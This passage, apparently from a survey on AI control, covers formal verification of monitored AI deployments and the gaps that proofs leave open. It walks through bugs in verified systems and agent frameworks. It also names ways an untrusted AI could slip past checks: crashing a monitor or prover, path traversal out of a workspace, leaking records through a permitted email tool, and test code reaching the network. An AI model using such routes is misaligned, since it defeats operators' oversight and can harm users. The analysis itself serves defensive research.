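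With the simplest definition of must-transitions, the merged state "proposal" has none, because no single state can follow both a benign and a harmful proposal. The checker couldn't even prove that the monitor and the human can prevent harm. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore let a must-transition lead to a set of states, as long as every detailed state that was merged has a step into that set. Flagging becomes a must-transition to the set containing "flagged benign" and "flagged harmful", and a player who uses it needs a strategy that works from both.

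The merged game then gives these verdicts:

| Claim | Merged game | Detailed game |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor and the human can prevent harm | true | true |
| The AI can force harm alone | false | false |
| The monitor can prevent harm alone | undefined | false |
| The monitor and the human can prevent harm and get every benign proposal carried out | undefined | true |

For the monitor alone, the attempted proof fails because the human may allow a flagged harmful proposal. The attempted refutation also fails, because the may-transitions let the monitor go to "work done" every time. The combined goal is undefined because the merged state no longer records whether a proposal was benign. Splitting "proposal" back into two states answers both questions, one yes and the other no. Engineers call this step *refinement*, and in a larger game they would split only the merged states that prevent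 an answer.

De Alfaro and colleagues prove that refining the abstract game never changes a definite verdict. This holds for every formula of their logic, including negated formulas and those that nest strategy operators for different groups. Alternating simulation does not cover a claim such as "the operators can keep the AI able to report a fault", which mentions two groups, but three-valued abstraction does.

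They also describe what an undefined verdict means when a player's goal is a condition on runs. In a three-valued game, unlike an ordinary turn-based one, sometimes neither side has a winning strategy made of must-transitions. The abstract game then has one refinement in which the operators win and another in which the AI wins. An undefined verdict therefore gives operators no assurance, even if most individual transitions look harmless.

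The method works for any number of players who take turns. It doesn't apply directly when players move at the same time, so as it stands it would not cover the game with two servers.

### Players who see only part of the state

Merging states hides information from the model checker, and in a real deployment the players also lack information. ATL is undecidable for such players if they remember the whole history. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) defines a two-way version of alternating simulation for these players and proves that it preserves ATL formulas when the strategy operator is interpreted in terms of the group's common knowledge. It also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether two games are related in this way.

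*An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) avoids this problem by building an abstraction that merges any two states that some member of the group can't tell apart. If one member confuses s with t and another confuses t with u, all three become one state. Every player sees the current state of the resulting game, so a computer can check it, in polynomial time for ATL. A strategy for the merged game makes the same move throughout each merged state, so no player has to react to a difference that they can't see.

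Labels and transitions in the merged game have three values, as before. The theorem covers formulas in which every strategy operator names the same group. If such a formula is true or false in the merged game, it has the same value in the original game with partial views and full memory.

We can try this on the variant of the small game in which the two kinds of proposal look alike to the monitor. Suppose the two flagged states also look alike to the human, and neither player confuses any other states. The merged game has five states: start, proposal, flagged, work done and harm. The operators can prevent harm in this merged game by flagging and blocking everything, so the verdict on that goal is "true" and carries over. The verdict on the combined goal, which also requires getting benign work done, is undefined, although the goal is false in this variant.

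The method can also fail to confirm an ability that the players have. In an example from Belardinelli and colleagues, two trains and a controller meet at a junction. One train and the controller can ensure that they first choose the left track together and then reach agreement before returning to the start. The abstraction merges four of the eight states into one, including two that neither the train nor the controller confuses directly. The merged state no longer records whether the train and the controller chose left, so the verdict is undefined.

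When this happens, the method looks for the "failure" state responsible and splits it. Repeated splitting may never produce an answer, because the original problem is undecidable, meaning that no method can settle every case.

### How much larger the games can be

Strategy Logic is more expressive than ATL\* because its formulas can quantify over strategies and assign them to players. A formula can, for example, give two players the same strategy. Checking these formulas also takes far longer, and in general no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the time. In *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction*, Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023) extended three-valued abstraction to this logic, proved that a verdict of true or false on the abstract game also holds in the original, and built a tool on top of an existing model checker.

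The test case is a scheduler in which several processes compete for a processor and an arbiter grants access to one at a time. The formula states that two processes never hold the processor at once. With three processes, the original game has only 21 states, but checking it took about an hour with one version of the model checker and 48 minutes with another. With four or more processes, both versions exceeded the three-hour limit. An expert then merged all states in which at least one process was waiting. With nine processes, this reduced 2,817 states and 5.9 million transitions to 12 states and 123 may-transitions, and the check took less than 30 seconds.

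Building that abstraction took 18 minutes, because the tool first generates the full game. With ten processes, the full game didn't fit into memory. A person who knew the system chose which states to merge, and a worse choice could have left the verdict undefined.

The formula in this benchmark quantifies over all strategies of all players, so it is a claim about every run. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how well the method handles claims that one group can succeed against another. The same researchers also generated 10,000 random formulas for the scheduler and got a definite answer for 83 percent of them. That is encouraging, but random formulas about one scheduler are weak evidence of how the method would handle the safety claims an operator would want to check, and the researchers call their evaluation preliminary.

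Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, simplify the description of each component without generating the full game. The user chooses which variables to remove, such as a voter's memory of how they voted. An algorithm estimates which values each variable can have at each point and replaces every step that depends on it with one step for each possible value. The simplified description allows everything the original did and possibly more. The user needs to know which details are irrelevant to the property, but not how to construct an abstraction.

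They tested this on a model of postal voting with an election authority and a growing number of voters. The property was that the authority never counts more votes than it has sent out voting packages, and never sends more packages than there are voters. With three candidates, they could check the original model for up to five voters, which took 25 seconds and covered about 5.2 million states. The strongest of their three abstractions reduced this to about 42,000 states and less than half a second. With it, they could check up to eight voters before running out of memory, a substantial gain because each extra voter multiplies the number of states several times over.

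Jamroga and Kim proved their method correct for claims about all runs and left strategic ability to future work. An engineer could therefore use it on ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬harm, after fixing how the monitor and the human behave. It doesn't yet support ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩G¬harm, where the operators' choices are still open. Removing a variable this way adds steps regardless of whose they are, and extra steps for the operators made the usual merge unsound.

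### Both games are still models

Each of these theorems relates two formal descriptions. If the real AI can act without making a proposal, but the engineer left that move out of the detailed game, a merged version of that game will lack it too. The alternating simulation between the two games still exists, and the verdict "true" carries over correctly from one incomplete model to the other. A more detailed game helps only if the added detail includes the missing move.

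Jamroga and Kim observe that it is often unclear how to create the model, especially when the system involves human behaviour, and that it is easy to make mistakes when writing down the right property. They say that in realistic cases, people don't know whether they are verifying what they think they are.

An engineer can use the definition of alternating simulation to list what must be true of the running system. Every move that the operators rely on in the game must be available in practice and have a result that the game allows for. Everything the AI can do must have a matching AI move in the game. The engineer can test the operators' moves one by one, because the game lists them, but nobody has a complete list of what the AI can do. Refinement proofs for agent software can extend the chain of models down to program code, and conformance tests can compare recorded runs with the game. Whether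 the lowest model in the chain includes every relevant action possible in the real system remains an empirical question.

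## What has gone wrong in verified systems once they were in use?

Some evidence comes from conventional software, where researchers have looked for faults in verified programs and protocols and traced them to assumptions behind the proofs. A proof holds for the running system only if its *trusted base* is correct. The trusted base includes the specification, the checking tools, the hardware and all the code that the proof doesn't cover.

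### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The most thorough study of this kind is by Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent despite crashes and lost messages, and programmers find such systems notoriously hard to get right. The study covers three of them, all with machine-checked proofs:

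- IronFleet and Verdi each copy a service onto several servers, using the protocols MultiPaxos and Raft. Their developers set out to prove *linearizability*, which means that clients get the answers they would get from a single server handling one request at a time.
- Chapar stores data under a weaker guarantee, *causal consistency*. A client who can see the effect of an event can also see its cause.

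All three are research prototypes, so the bugs come from a deliberate search and not from accidents in service.

In each system, the verified code relies on the operating system to send packets and write files. A layer of unverified code, which the study calls the shim layer, connects the two. The developers also write the specification by hand and run the verifier through scripts. The shim layer, specification and scripts typically amount to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of a trusted base that also includes the operating system and the verifier.

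Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the three systems. They read the code and specifications to find out what the developers had assumed, then tried to violate those assumptions. They built a fuzzer, a testing program that duplicated and reordered packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors from the operating system. They also checked each system for bugs they had found in the other two and for bugs known from unverified systems.

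| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Interface (shim) layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The paper's text mentions four tool bugs, but its itemised list has three, which fits the total of 16.

All eleven bugs in the interface layer came from a mismatch between the behavior the verified code relied on and what the layer did. Five involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Verdi's server, for example, worked only if a single read from the network returned a whole request, and threw an exception when it got part of one. It also erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

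Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can drop or duplicate packets. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one, and a client could then see an effect without its cause, which causal consistency rules out. The developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model describes.

One of the Verdi bugs was in code that the tools had generated from verified code. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries used up the stack, a limited area of memory, and crashed the leading server. The proof did not cover memory use. In a real deployment, the recovering server could have crashed the others one after another.

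Two of the bugs were in specifications. Clients may resend a request if they get no answer, so applications usually expect the servers to carry out each request exactly once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check for duplicates by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their understanding of linearizability doesn't include this property. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. The other bug was in a test program for Chapar, where an assertion repeated the condition of the branch it was in, so it could never fail.

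IronFleet's build tool looked for errors in the verifier's output but stopped reading after the first message. If the prover crashed, the crash message came later in the output, so the tool reported success and built the program. The prover did crash, because the distribution included incompatible libraries. Together, these two bugs let any program pass, even one that asserted "false". Another bug made the verifier report that there were no errors after a user interrupted it. None of these bugs was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

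Bugs in the three locations undermine a guarantee in different ways. An interface bug makes one of the theorem's premises false, so the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the running system. A specification bug leaves a true theorem that is weaker than its users think, as when an operator verifies ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩G¬harm and expects it to guarantee that benign work gets done as well. With a tool bug, the tool may report that it has proved a theorem when it hasn't.

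### No bugs in the verified protocols

Fonseca and colleagues also searched specifically for errors in how the three systems implemented their protocols, and found none in more than eight months. This is strong evidence for verification, because programmers often make mistakes when implementing these protocols. For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, with at least one in each system.

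The researchers warn against comparing the total counts. The unverified systems have many more features and users, and the researchers relied on existing bug reports for those systems instead of searching for new bugs. Comparing protocol bugs is still informative, because the protocol is the part that the developers of the three prototypes had verified.

The study's explanation is that a verified component violates a verified property only if the programmer makes a mistake and an error in the specification or the tools hides it. In the interface layer, as in ordinary software, one programming mistake can be enough to cause a failure. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no interface bugs.

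Three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed bugs, especially in parts of the trusted base they examined less closely, such as the operating system. The only earlier study of this kind that they know of found a similar pattern in compilers. Its tests of 11 compilers found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a verified compiler.

The developers confirmed all the reported problems and fixed several. Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests focus on what surrounds the verified code. Some run the interface layer separately under bad network and disk conditions. Others deliberately break the implementation to check whether the verifier detects the error, or give the verifier a task it should reject.

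An engineer can apply the last two ideas to a game model with almost no effort. In the small game, deleting the human's option to block a flagged harmful proposal should change the result for ⟨⟨monitor, human⟩⟩G¬harm from true to false. If the checker still returns true, there is an error in the formula, the model or the tool.

### WPA2 and the installation of keys

The WPA2 protocol protects most Wi-Fi traffic, or did for many years. A device joins a network through a *four-way handshake*, in which it and the access point confirm that they share a secret, such as the Wi-Fi password, and derive a fresh key for their traffic. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) gave a formal proof for the standard that defines this handshake, with a separate proof for each part of the protocol. They stated that the proof holds for various failure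 recovery strategies and configuration options.

Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, listed the reasons for trusting WPA2 then: nobody had found an attack in over a decade apart from guessing passwords, one proof showed that the negotiated key stays secret, and another showed that the encryption is secure. The paper of the same name by Vanhoef and Piessens then showed that an attacker could bypass this protection without knowing the password.

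The weakness arises between the handshake and the encryption. A device first *derives* the key and then *installs* it, meaning it starts encrypting with it. Each encrypted message uses a number called a nonce, which must never repeat under the same key. Installing a key resets the nonce to its starting value. The standard allows the access point to resend a handshake message if no confirmation arrives. A device that had already installed the key would then install it again and reuse the same nonces. This can happen by accident when radio noise destroys a confirmation. An attacker who causes it deliberately can decrypt messages and, with some of the encryption options, forge them.

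The encryption is secure only if nonces don't repeat, but the proof for the handshake did not cover what happens to nonces when a device installs a key. The security results for the encryption and the handshake could therefore both be correct even though the combination was insecure.

Whether the theorem of 2005 stayed true depends on which of its claims one looks at. The attack doesn't reveal the negotiated key, and it doesn't allow anyone to impersonate a device or an access point in the handshake. The main conclusions about secrecy and authentication therefore survived. But Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, identified three simplifications in the older proof:

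- It did not explicitly consider the properties of the encryption.
- It modelled the sequence number of the group key, which protects broadcast messages, but none of the other counters. It also stated that this number only ever increases, which is false of devices that follow the standard.
- It treated each handshake as a straight line of steps and left out the transitions that lead back to an earlier state, which are the ones that allow counters to be reset.

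The second point means that the proof contained a claim that was true in the model but false of real devices that followed the standard, so the proof was not merely incomplete. Cremers and colleagues add that any one of the three simplifications would have hidden the attack, so an engineer who corrected only two of them would still have missed it.

The first repairs had not been proven secure. Vanhoef and Piessens gave an informal argument for their proposed countermeasures, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different countermeasure. A year later, in *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed the official countermeasure and reported flaws in patches. Some of the new attacks involved a power-saving sleep mode, which seems to have little to do with security.

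Cremers and colleagues then built a model detailed enough to contain these attacks. It has seven types of state machine, covering the four-way handshake, the distribution of group keys and the sleep mode, and it allows any number of devices and sessions. They analysed it with Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols. Without countermeasures, the model exhibits the known attacks, which helps confirm that it includes the relevant behaviour. With two countermeasures in place, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. A device must not reset the nonce of a key it's already using, and it must delete the group key before it enters sleep mode. The analysis consists of around 70 intermediate and main results, which Tamarin proves in about two hours with some manual guidance.

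When they had to simplify, they mostly did so in the attacker's favour. In their model, a single repeated nonce gives the attacker the whole key, although in reality it often reveals less. Devices in the model can also send unencrypted messages after installing a key. Giving the AI every action it might be able to take in a game model is the same precaution.

Other simplifications may exclude things that real devices do. The model doesn't let a session run a four-way handshake and a group-key handshake at the same time. The researchers believe this agrees with the standard, but they had to infer it from the text. If some devices do run both at once, the proof doesn't cover them. The researchers also leave open whether an attacker can make a receiving device reinstall a group key, which could let it accept old broadcast messages again.

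The model also leaves out side channels and faults in individual products. For example, some Wi-Fi chips kept encrypting and sending data after the device disconnected from the network, a flaw known as Kr00k. The standard does not permit this, so the flaw does not contradict the proof, but it still put users of those chips at risk.

### seL4 and the passage of time

The seL4 kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can access which memory and devices. In *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's C code, which means that if an administrator configures the kernel to keep two programs apart, one can't learn anything about the other through the data that the kernel manages. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and some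 low-level assembly code are correct.

The proof doesn't account for how long operations take, so it doesn't rule out leaks through timing. Programs on the same processor share a cache, a small, fast memory. If one program fills the cache, another program's memory accesses become slower, and the second program can learn something about the first by measuring the delay. Murray and colleagues said that their proof did not cover such leaks.

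In *The Last Mile* (2014), Cock, Ge, Murray and colleagues measured two timing channels on seL4, using about 2,000 hours of observations. One was the cache channel, and the other used the response times of a widely used encryption library. They also tested several defences, which worked well on older processors but less well on newer ones. The theorem remained true because it did not cover timing, but an operator who read it as "no information flows between these programs" without that qualification would have been wrong.

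Ge, Yarom and colleagues responded in *Time Protection* (2019) by redesigning parts of the kernel so that programs in different security domains use separate portions of the shared cache. When the kernel switches between domains, it also clears the state it can't divide and makes the switch take a constant amount of time. The researchers tested this design by measurement on two processor families, so their results depend on the hardware they tested in a way that the 2013 theorem about the C code does not.

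The seL4 researchers had named their omission in advance, and Murray and others measured it about eighteen months later. The gap in the WPA2 analysis went unnoticed for twelve years. Testers can start from a written list of omissions, though the list alone doesn't make a system safer.

### What the cases can show about AI deployments

None of these systems contained an AI that its operators had to treat as hostile, and they aren't a random sample of verified software, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often a verified deployment of untrusted AI will fail. They are more useful as a guide to where the faults are likely to be. In a monitored deployment, the interface layer corresponds to the code that turns the AI's output into a proposal for the monitor, passes on the verdict and carries out the approved action. A game model usually reduces all of this to a single move.

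One of the Verdi bugs shows how much such a reduction can hide. The server separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not distinguish these from the same characters inside a client's data, so it could treat one command as several. If the same fault occurred between the monitor and the program that executes proposals, the monitor could approve one harmless action and the program could also carry out a second, unreviewed one. In the game, that second action corresponds to the AI action that bypasses the monitor.

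Crashes also matter more in this setting. According to Fonseca and colleagues, nine of the eleven interface bugs made servers crash or hang. The game model assumes that the monitor never crashes. If the deployment waits when no verdict arrives, the AI's work stops, but if it continues without the monitor, the AI has a reason to cause a crash.

The largest difference is in what exposes a system's omissions. Many of the bugs in the study need an unusual event, such as a server crash at a particular moment or a backlog of half a million requests. In ordinary use, such events may be so rare that a fault does little damage for years. An AI that looks for a way around its safeguards can try unusual inputs on purpose and repeat whatever works. WPA2 had a similar history. Noise could always have caused a device to reinstall a key, but this became a serious danger only once somebody understood it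 and could trigger it at will. A low failure rate in normal operation is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand an opponent who chooses the conditions.

An AI may also write the code that operators want to verify, or even the proof. Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of verification tools matters more if the programmer is an adversary. An honest programmer would hit IronFleet's build bug only by accident and would probably want it fixed, but a hostile one could crash the prover deliberately and submit any program at all. Operators who accept proofs from an untrusted AI should run the checker themselves, on a machine that the AI can't influence, and treat anything other than an explicit success as a failure.

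The absence of protocol bugs is relevant here too, because experts who knew the typical mistakes deliberately looked for them and had the source code. Their search is closer to what a hostile AI might do than ordinary use is, so it gives some reason to expect that verification removes the faults it covers even when someone is searching for them. Verification also leaves testers with much less code to examine. But a small team searched three prototypes, and an AI system could make far more attempts against the unverified parts.

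## What does a machine-checked proof about an AI agent framework leave to assumption?

A language model only produces text. For it to read a file or send a message, ordinary software called an *agent framework* has to turn the text into an action and carry it out. Because this software is conventional code, engineers can verify it with the methods they use for kernels and network protocols. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, did this for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, and believe that theirs is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. They prove that the framework keeps to a policy whatever the AI tries, however well or badly the AI was trained. The result depends on their assumption that the AI can affect the world only through the framework.

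### An AI that may choose any listed action

Moon and Varshney wrote their model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the AI as a procedure without a body. Its declaration specifies only that it returns a value of the type `Action`, so the proof has to cover every value of that type at every step. Verification engineers call this *havoc*.

In the small game, this corresponds to letting the AI make any of its moves while the monitor and the human follow a fixed program. The claim to prove then has the form ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬harm. But an engineer wrote the type `Action`, so the AI in the proof can choose only actions the engineer listed.

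The method works for rules about the AI's action and its arguments, the effect the framework emits, and the state of the system. Moon and Varshney call such rules *boundary-enforceable*. "The agent reads only files in its workspace" is an example, but "The agent doesn't deceive the user" is not, because whether the AI follows that rule depends on what its text means.

### The theorem and its proof

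The proof relates two state machines, an abstract model and a concrete description of the framework. In both, an action by the AI leads from one state to another and emits an event, such as "read this file". An action that the framework rejects emits an event with no effect. Every action has at least one possible result in every state, so neither machine can get stuck.

A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true of a step if the policy permits action a in state s to emit event e and lead to state s′. The abstract machine has a policy Πₘ and the concrete one a policy Πᵢ. The concrete machine *refines* the abstract one if there is a relation between their states and a relation between their events that meet three conditions:

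- **R1, initial states.** The state relation pairs the two initial states.
- **R2, steps.** Suppose the state relation pairs sₘ with sᵢ, and the concrete machine can go from sᵢ to sᵢ′ on action a while emitting eᵢ. Then the abstract machine can go from sₘ to some sₘ′ on the same action while emitting some eₘ, such that the state relation pairs sₘ′ with sᵢ′ and the event relation pairs eₘ with eᵢ.
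- **R3, safety.** For any two steps matched in this way, if Πₘ permits the abstract step, Πᵢ permits the concrete one.

R1 and R2 require ordinary simulation, which is the right relation for claims about all runs, and also that both machines respond to the same action. R3 is needed because without it the event relation could pair a harmless abstract event with a harmful concrete one.

The soundness theorem has two premises. Every step of the abstract machine must satisfy Πₘ for every possible sequence of actions, and the concrete machine must refine the abstract one. Together, these imply that every step of the concrete machine satisfies Πᵢ, no matter which AI chooses the actions.

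To prove this, take any AI and any run of the concrete machine it could produce. By R1, the abstract machine starts in a matching state. Applying R2 one step at a time gives a run of the abstract machine with the same actions. The first premise covers all sequences of actions, so every step of that run satisfies Πₘ. By R3, every step of the concrete run then satisfies Πᵢ.

This argument represents the AI only as a list of actions, so the AI's intelligence and motives make no difference. The argument also covers an AI that chooses at random, because it applies separately to each run that the AI's choices could produce. The theorem is easy to prove because most of the work is in showing that the two premises hold for a particular framework, which Dafny checks.

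### Every effect has to pass through the interface

The theorem concerns events in the concrete machine, which is still a model. A corollary extends it to the deployed system if each externally visible effect of the running system corresponds to an event in the concrete machine. Every such effect then satisfies Πᵢ. Moon and Varshney call this condition *effect exclusivity*. They don't prove it, and no proof about the two machines could, because it depends on whether the running system has effects that the machines leave out.

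A program that only produces text can still get around the interface, because a permitted tool can do more than its event in the model represents. Suppose a permitted tool runs a software project's tests, and the AI has written one of them. That test could open a network connection, while the model contains only the event "run tests". This is the small game with the extra move "act directly", where no improvement to the monitor helps. The effects that Moon and Varshney list as outside the theorem include direct Python calls, files and networks that the process can reach without the interface, concurrency, and faults in the runtime, the kernel or the hardware.

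Security engineers have long called this requirement *complete mediation*, meaning that every access to a protected object must pass through the check that governs it. Other recent proofs about agents rely on it. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that every reachable state is safe, provided that mediation is complete and that executing an action has no unmodelled side effects. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives seven conditions that a runtime must meet, some of them easy to overlook. For example, showing the user a reply must not cause anything the AI can observe, such as an image loading. A new session must also erase everything the AI retained from untrusted content. A runtime doesn't meet the conditions if the agent runs a browser that the monitor doesn't control.

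*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) treats the assumption in the most detail. In its design, the agent attaches a proof to each tool call, and a program called the Airlock executes the call only if the proof shows that the agreed rules will continue to hold. The rules apply to the Airlock's records, so two further conditions connect the records to the world. *Fidelity* means that the records still describe the world correctly while calls are running. *Adequacy* means that if the records obey the rules and describe the world correctly, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended.

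An agent with its own access to the world can break fidelity, for example by deleting emails while a tool is reading the mailbox. If engineers included everything the agent might do in the model of each tool, and the agent could break the rules during any call, the Airlock could never approve a call. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore assume *isolation*, meaning that the agent acts on the system only through calls that the Airlock runs. They prove that anything that can happen during a call with an isolated agent present can also happen with no agent running, so engineers can check the tools once and reuse the result for every agent. Isolation is sufficient but not necessary, since an agent may keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything it could do there and the required properties still hold.

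Effect exclusivity is only one part of the trusted base. For the deployed version of PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney's list amounts to this:

| Trusted part | What has to be true of it |
|---|---|
| The policy Πᵢ | It forbids everything the operators want to forbid |
| The state and event relations | They match concrete states and events with the right abstract ones |
| The link between events and effects | Every real effect appears as an event |
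| The parser and the code that passes actions on | They supply only values of the type `Action` |
| Dafny's verifier and compiler | The verifier accepts only valid proofs, and the compiled program behaves like the verified source |

The proof assumes nothing about the AI, its training or its prompts. It does assume that the parser does nothing except supply an action, so the parser must not, for example, execute part of the AI's text. If the parser misreads the text and supplies the wrong action, the guarantee still holds, because the proof covers every action.

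Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified distributed systems, all of them in specifications, connecting code or tools, which are all on this list. Moon and Varshney say that their theorem describes the concrete state machine, not the running Python program. The state machine doesn't represent concurrency, timing, side channels or hardware behaviour.

### PocketFlow and the checks on its specification

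PocketFlow represents a task as a graph. Each node does part of the work and emits an action, and the framework follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node. The verified version offers four kinds of action, and its policy allows the agent to read only files under its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

Dafny compiled the verified code to Python, and Moon and Varshney ran the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions. The program recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the compiler but weak evidence of effect exclusivity, because the program could have caused effects that it didn't record.

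Language models wrote the specification, the state machines and the refinement proof. One risk is that a model with access to the code writes a policy that merely describes what the code does, which the code then satisfies trivially. The researchers therefore withheld the code from the step that writes the policy. That step receives only a description of the interface and a template of properties. Before the final verification, the result has to pass three gates:

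- **Resolution.** Dafny can parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline reduces the proof's main invariant to a basic well-formedness condition and empties the lemmas. Dafny must reject this version, since a specification that accepts an empty proof demands nothing.
- **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof file. Dafny must reject this version too.

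In four runs on two example agents, everything passed the gates and Dafny verified every final proof, but one of the specifications still had a serious gap. Verification took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph.

The agent retrieves documents and may read only those on an approved list. The template had fields only for file paths and tool calls, not documents. When the policy-writing step had no access to the code, it recorded each document in the field for tool calls and required it to be on the approved list. The naming was odd, but the rule was correct. For comparison, the researchers also gave this step access to the code. It then found that the agent had no field matching tool calls and left the template's field empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls, and no rule restricted which documents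 the agent could read.

Both versions passed all three gates, so a specification with one of its three rules switched off passed checks designed to catch empty specifications. The gates test whether the proof as a whole depends on its invariant and can detect errors, but not whether each rule ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every rule in the policy applies to at least one event that can occur. Two agents and four runs are too few to show how often specifications contain a rule that never applies.

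### A permitted action with a harmful argument

A policy can also be too weak even when every rule in it works. Suppose the approved list contains a tool called `send_email`, and the workspace contains a file of customer records. The AI reads the file and emails it to a stranger. The file's path is under the workspace folder, the tool is on the list, and the agent has taken only two steps. All three rules hold, so the theorem remains true even though the agent has leaked the records.

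The PocketFlow policy checks which tool the AI calls, but not what it passes to the tool. For files, the published lemma guarantees only that each path begins with the name of the workspace folder. The path `/workspace/../private/keys` begins with `/workspace`, but on most systems it leads out of that folder. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the AI could read that file without violating the lemma.

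The method allows a stricter policy, because boundary-enforceable rules may refer to a call's arguments. In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, a travel agent's contract lets it send a passport only to the designated consulate. When an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent can't prove that the call respects the contract, so the Airlock refuses it. This works without detecting that the email is an attack, but only if the operators thought to restrict the recipient when they wrote the contract.

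Some tool arguments are too expressive to restrict usefully. An email's recipient is easy to restrict, but its body can contain anything, including a disguised secret. If the list of permitted tools includes one that runs arbitrary shell commands, the agent can do nearly anything. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then only as strong as the restrictions on the shell itself, and they conclude that framework designers should expose a narrow set of actions. That is sensible, but it leaves the guarantee most limited for the agents people find most useful, such as coding agents, which need to run code.

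### Is a universal guarantee stronger than a test?

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the adversarial scenarios about which each makes a claim. *Empirical* guarantees cover the inputs that somebody tested, *distributional* ones cover inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and *universal* ones cover every value of the action type. They write the ranking as

S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal),

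where S is the set of scenarios covered. They class red teaming and sandboxes as empirical and containment verification as universal.

For attacks that consist of listed actions, the proof covers every sequence, while a tester can try only a few thousand. But suppose a tester finds that code written by the AI can reach the network from inside the tool that runs tests. That scenario belongs to S(empirical) because there is a test result for it. It does not belong to S(universal), because no event in the model represents the connection, so the theorem doesn't cover it. S(empirical) is therefore not a subset of S(universal), and since the proof also covers countless sequences that nobody tested, neither set contains the other.

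Moon and Varshney qualify the ranking elsewhere in the paper. They call containment verification stronger than sandboxing only for threats that pass through the verified interface. They recommend using both, with the verified framework preventing forbidden effects at the interface and the sandbox limiting damage from bugs or bypasses below it. They also note that sandboxes have weaknesses, citing Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets a program gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

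The framework and the sandbox aren't independent layers, although using both is still good advice. Ciliberto and colleagues isolate the agent by running it in a container or small virtual machine. Its only network route, where the contract allows one, is to the company that provides the AI model. The claim that every effect passes through the interface therefore depends partly on the sandbox. If the AI's code escapes, the operators lose both the sandbox and the main premise of the framework's guarantee. The framework would still reject forbidden actions submitted to it, but the AI could take those actions without submitting them.

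Moon and Varshney also argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI systems become more capable, because it depends on deterministic code matching a specification. A more capable AI doesn't create new gaps in unchanged code, but it is more likely to find the existing ones, so the risk to the operators can still grow.

### A governance model tested on random inputs

*Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) takes a similar approach in Rocq, a proof assistant. Programs in its design can act only by issuing *directives*, such as a request to call a language model, store data or contact a website. A governance operator wraps the code that carries out the directives, runs four checks before each one, and performs three steps afterwards, including recording what happened. If a check fails, the program loops forever without doing anything. The main theorem holds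 for every program and for any code that carries out the directives, so it covers whatever a language model might return.

The theorem's definition of safety is weaker than this description suggests. The definition in a companion paper, McCann's *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), uses a flag that starts as false and allows external effects only while the flag is true. Any check, even a failed one, sets the flag to true, and later effects leave it true. A program that ran one check, ignored a refusal and then contacted any number of websites would count as safe. McCann's operator doesn't behave like this, because it repeats the checks for each directive and stops after a refusal. A separate theorem in the companion paper states that a refused directive has no external effect, which the main theorem alone doesn't guarantee.

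The companion paper also describes tests intended to connect the proofs to the running system. McCann translated the Rocq specification into a 148-line reference program and compared its decisions with those of the production software, testing seven properties with 10,000 random inputs each. On input 188, the specification allowed a directive to execute a command, but the production software refused it because a permission was missing from the software's list. The bug would have blocked legitimate work without letting anything forbidden through. After the repair, McCann found no differences in more than 70,000 inputs.

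How much this shows about the deployed system is unclear, because the paper is inconsistent about what McCann tested. The methods section describes a comparison with the production software, but the limitations section describes the tests as comparing the Rocq model with the reference program, not directly with the production software. In either case, the test generator drew on the kinds of directive in the model, so no number of tests could have included an effect that bypasses the directives. McCann explicitly assumes that there are no hidden effects and states that the theorems are "not end-to-end guarantees about compiled binaries".

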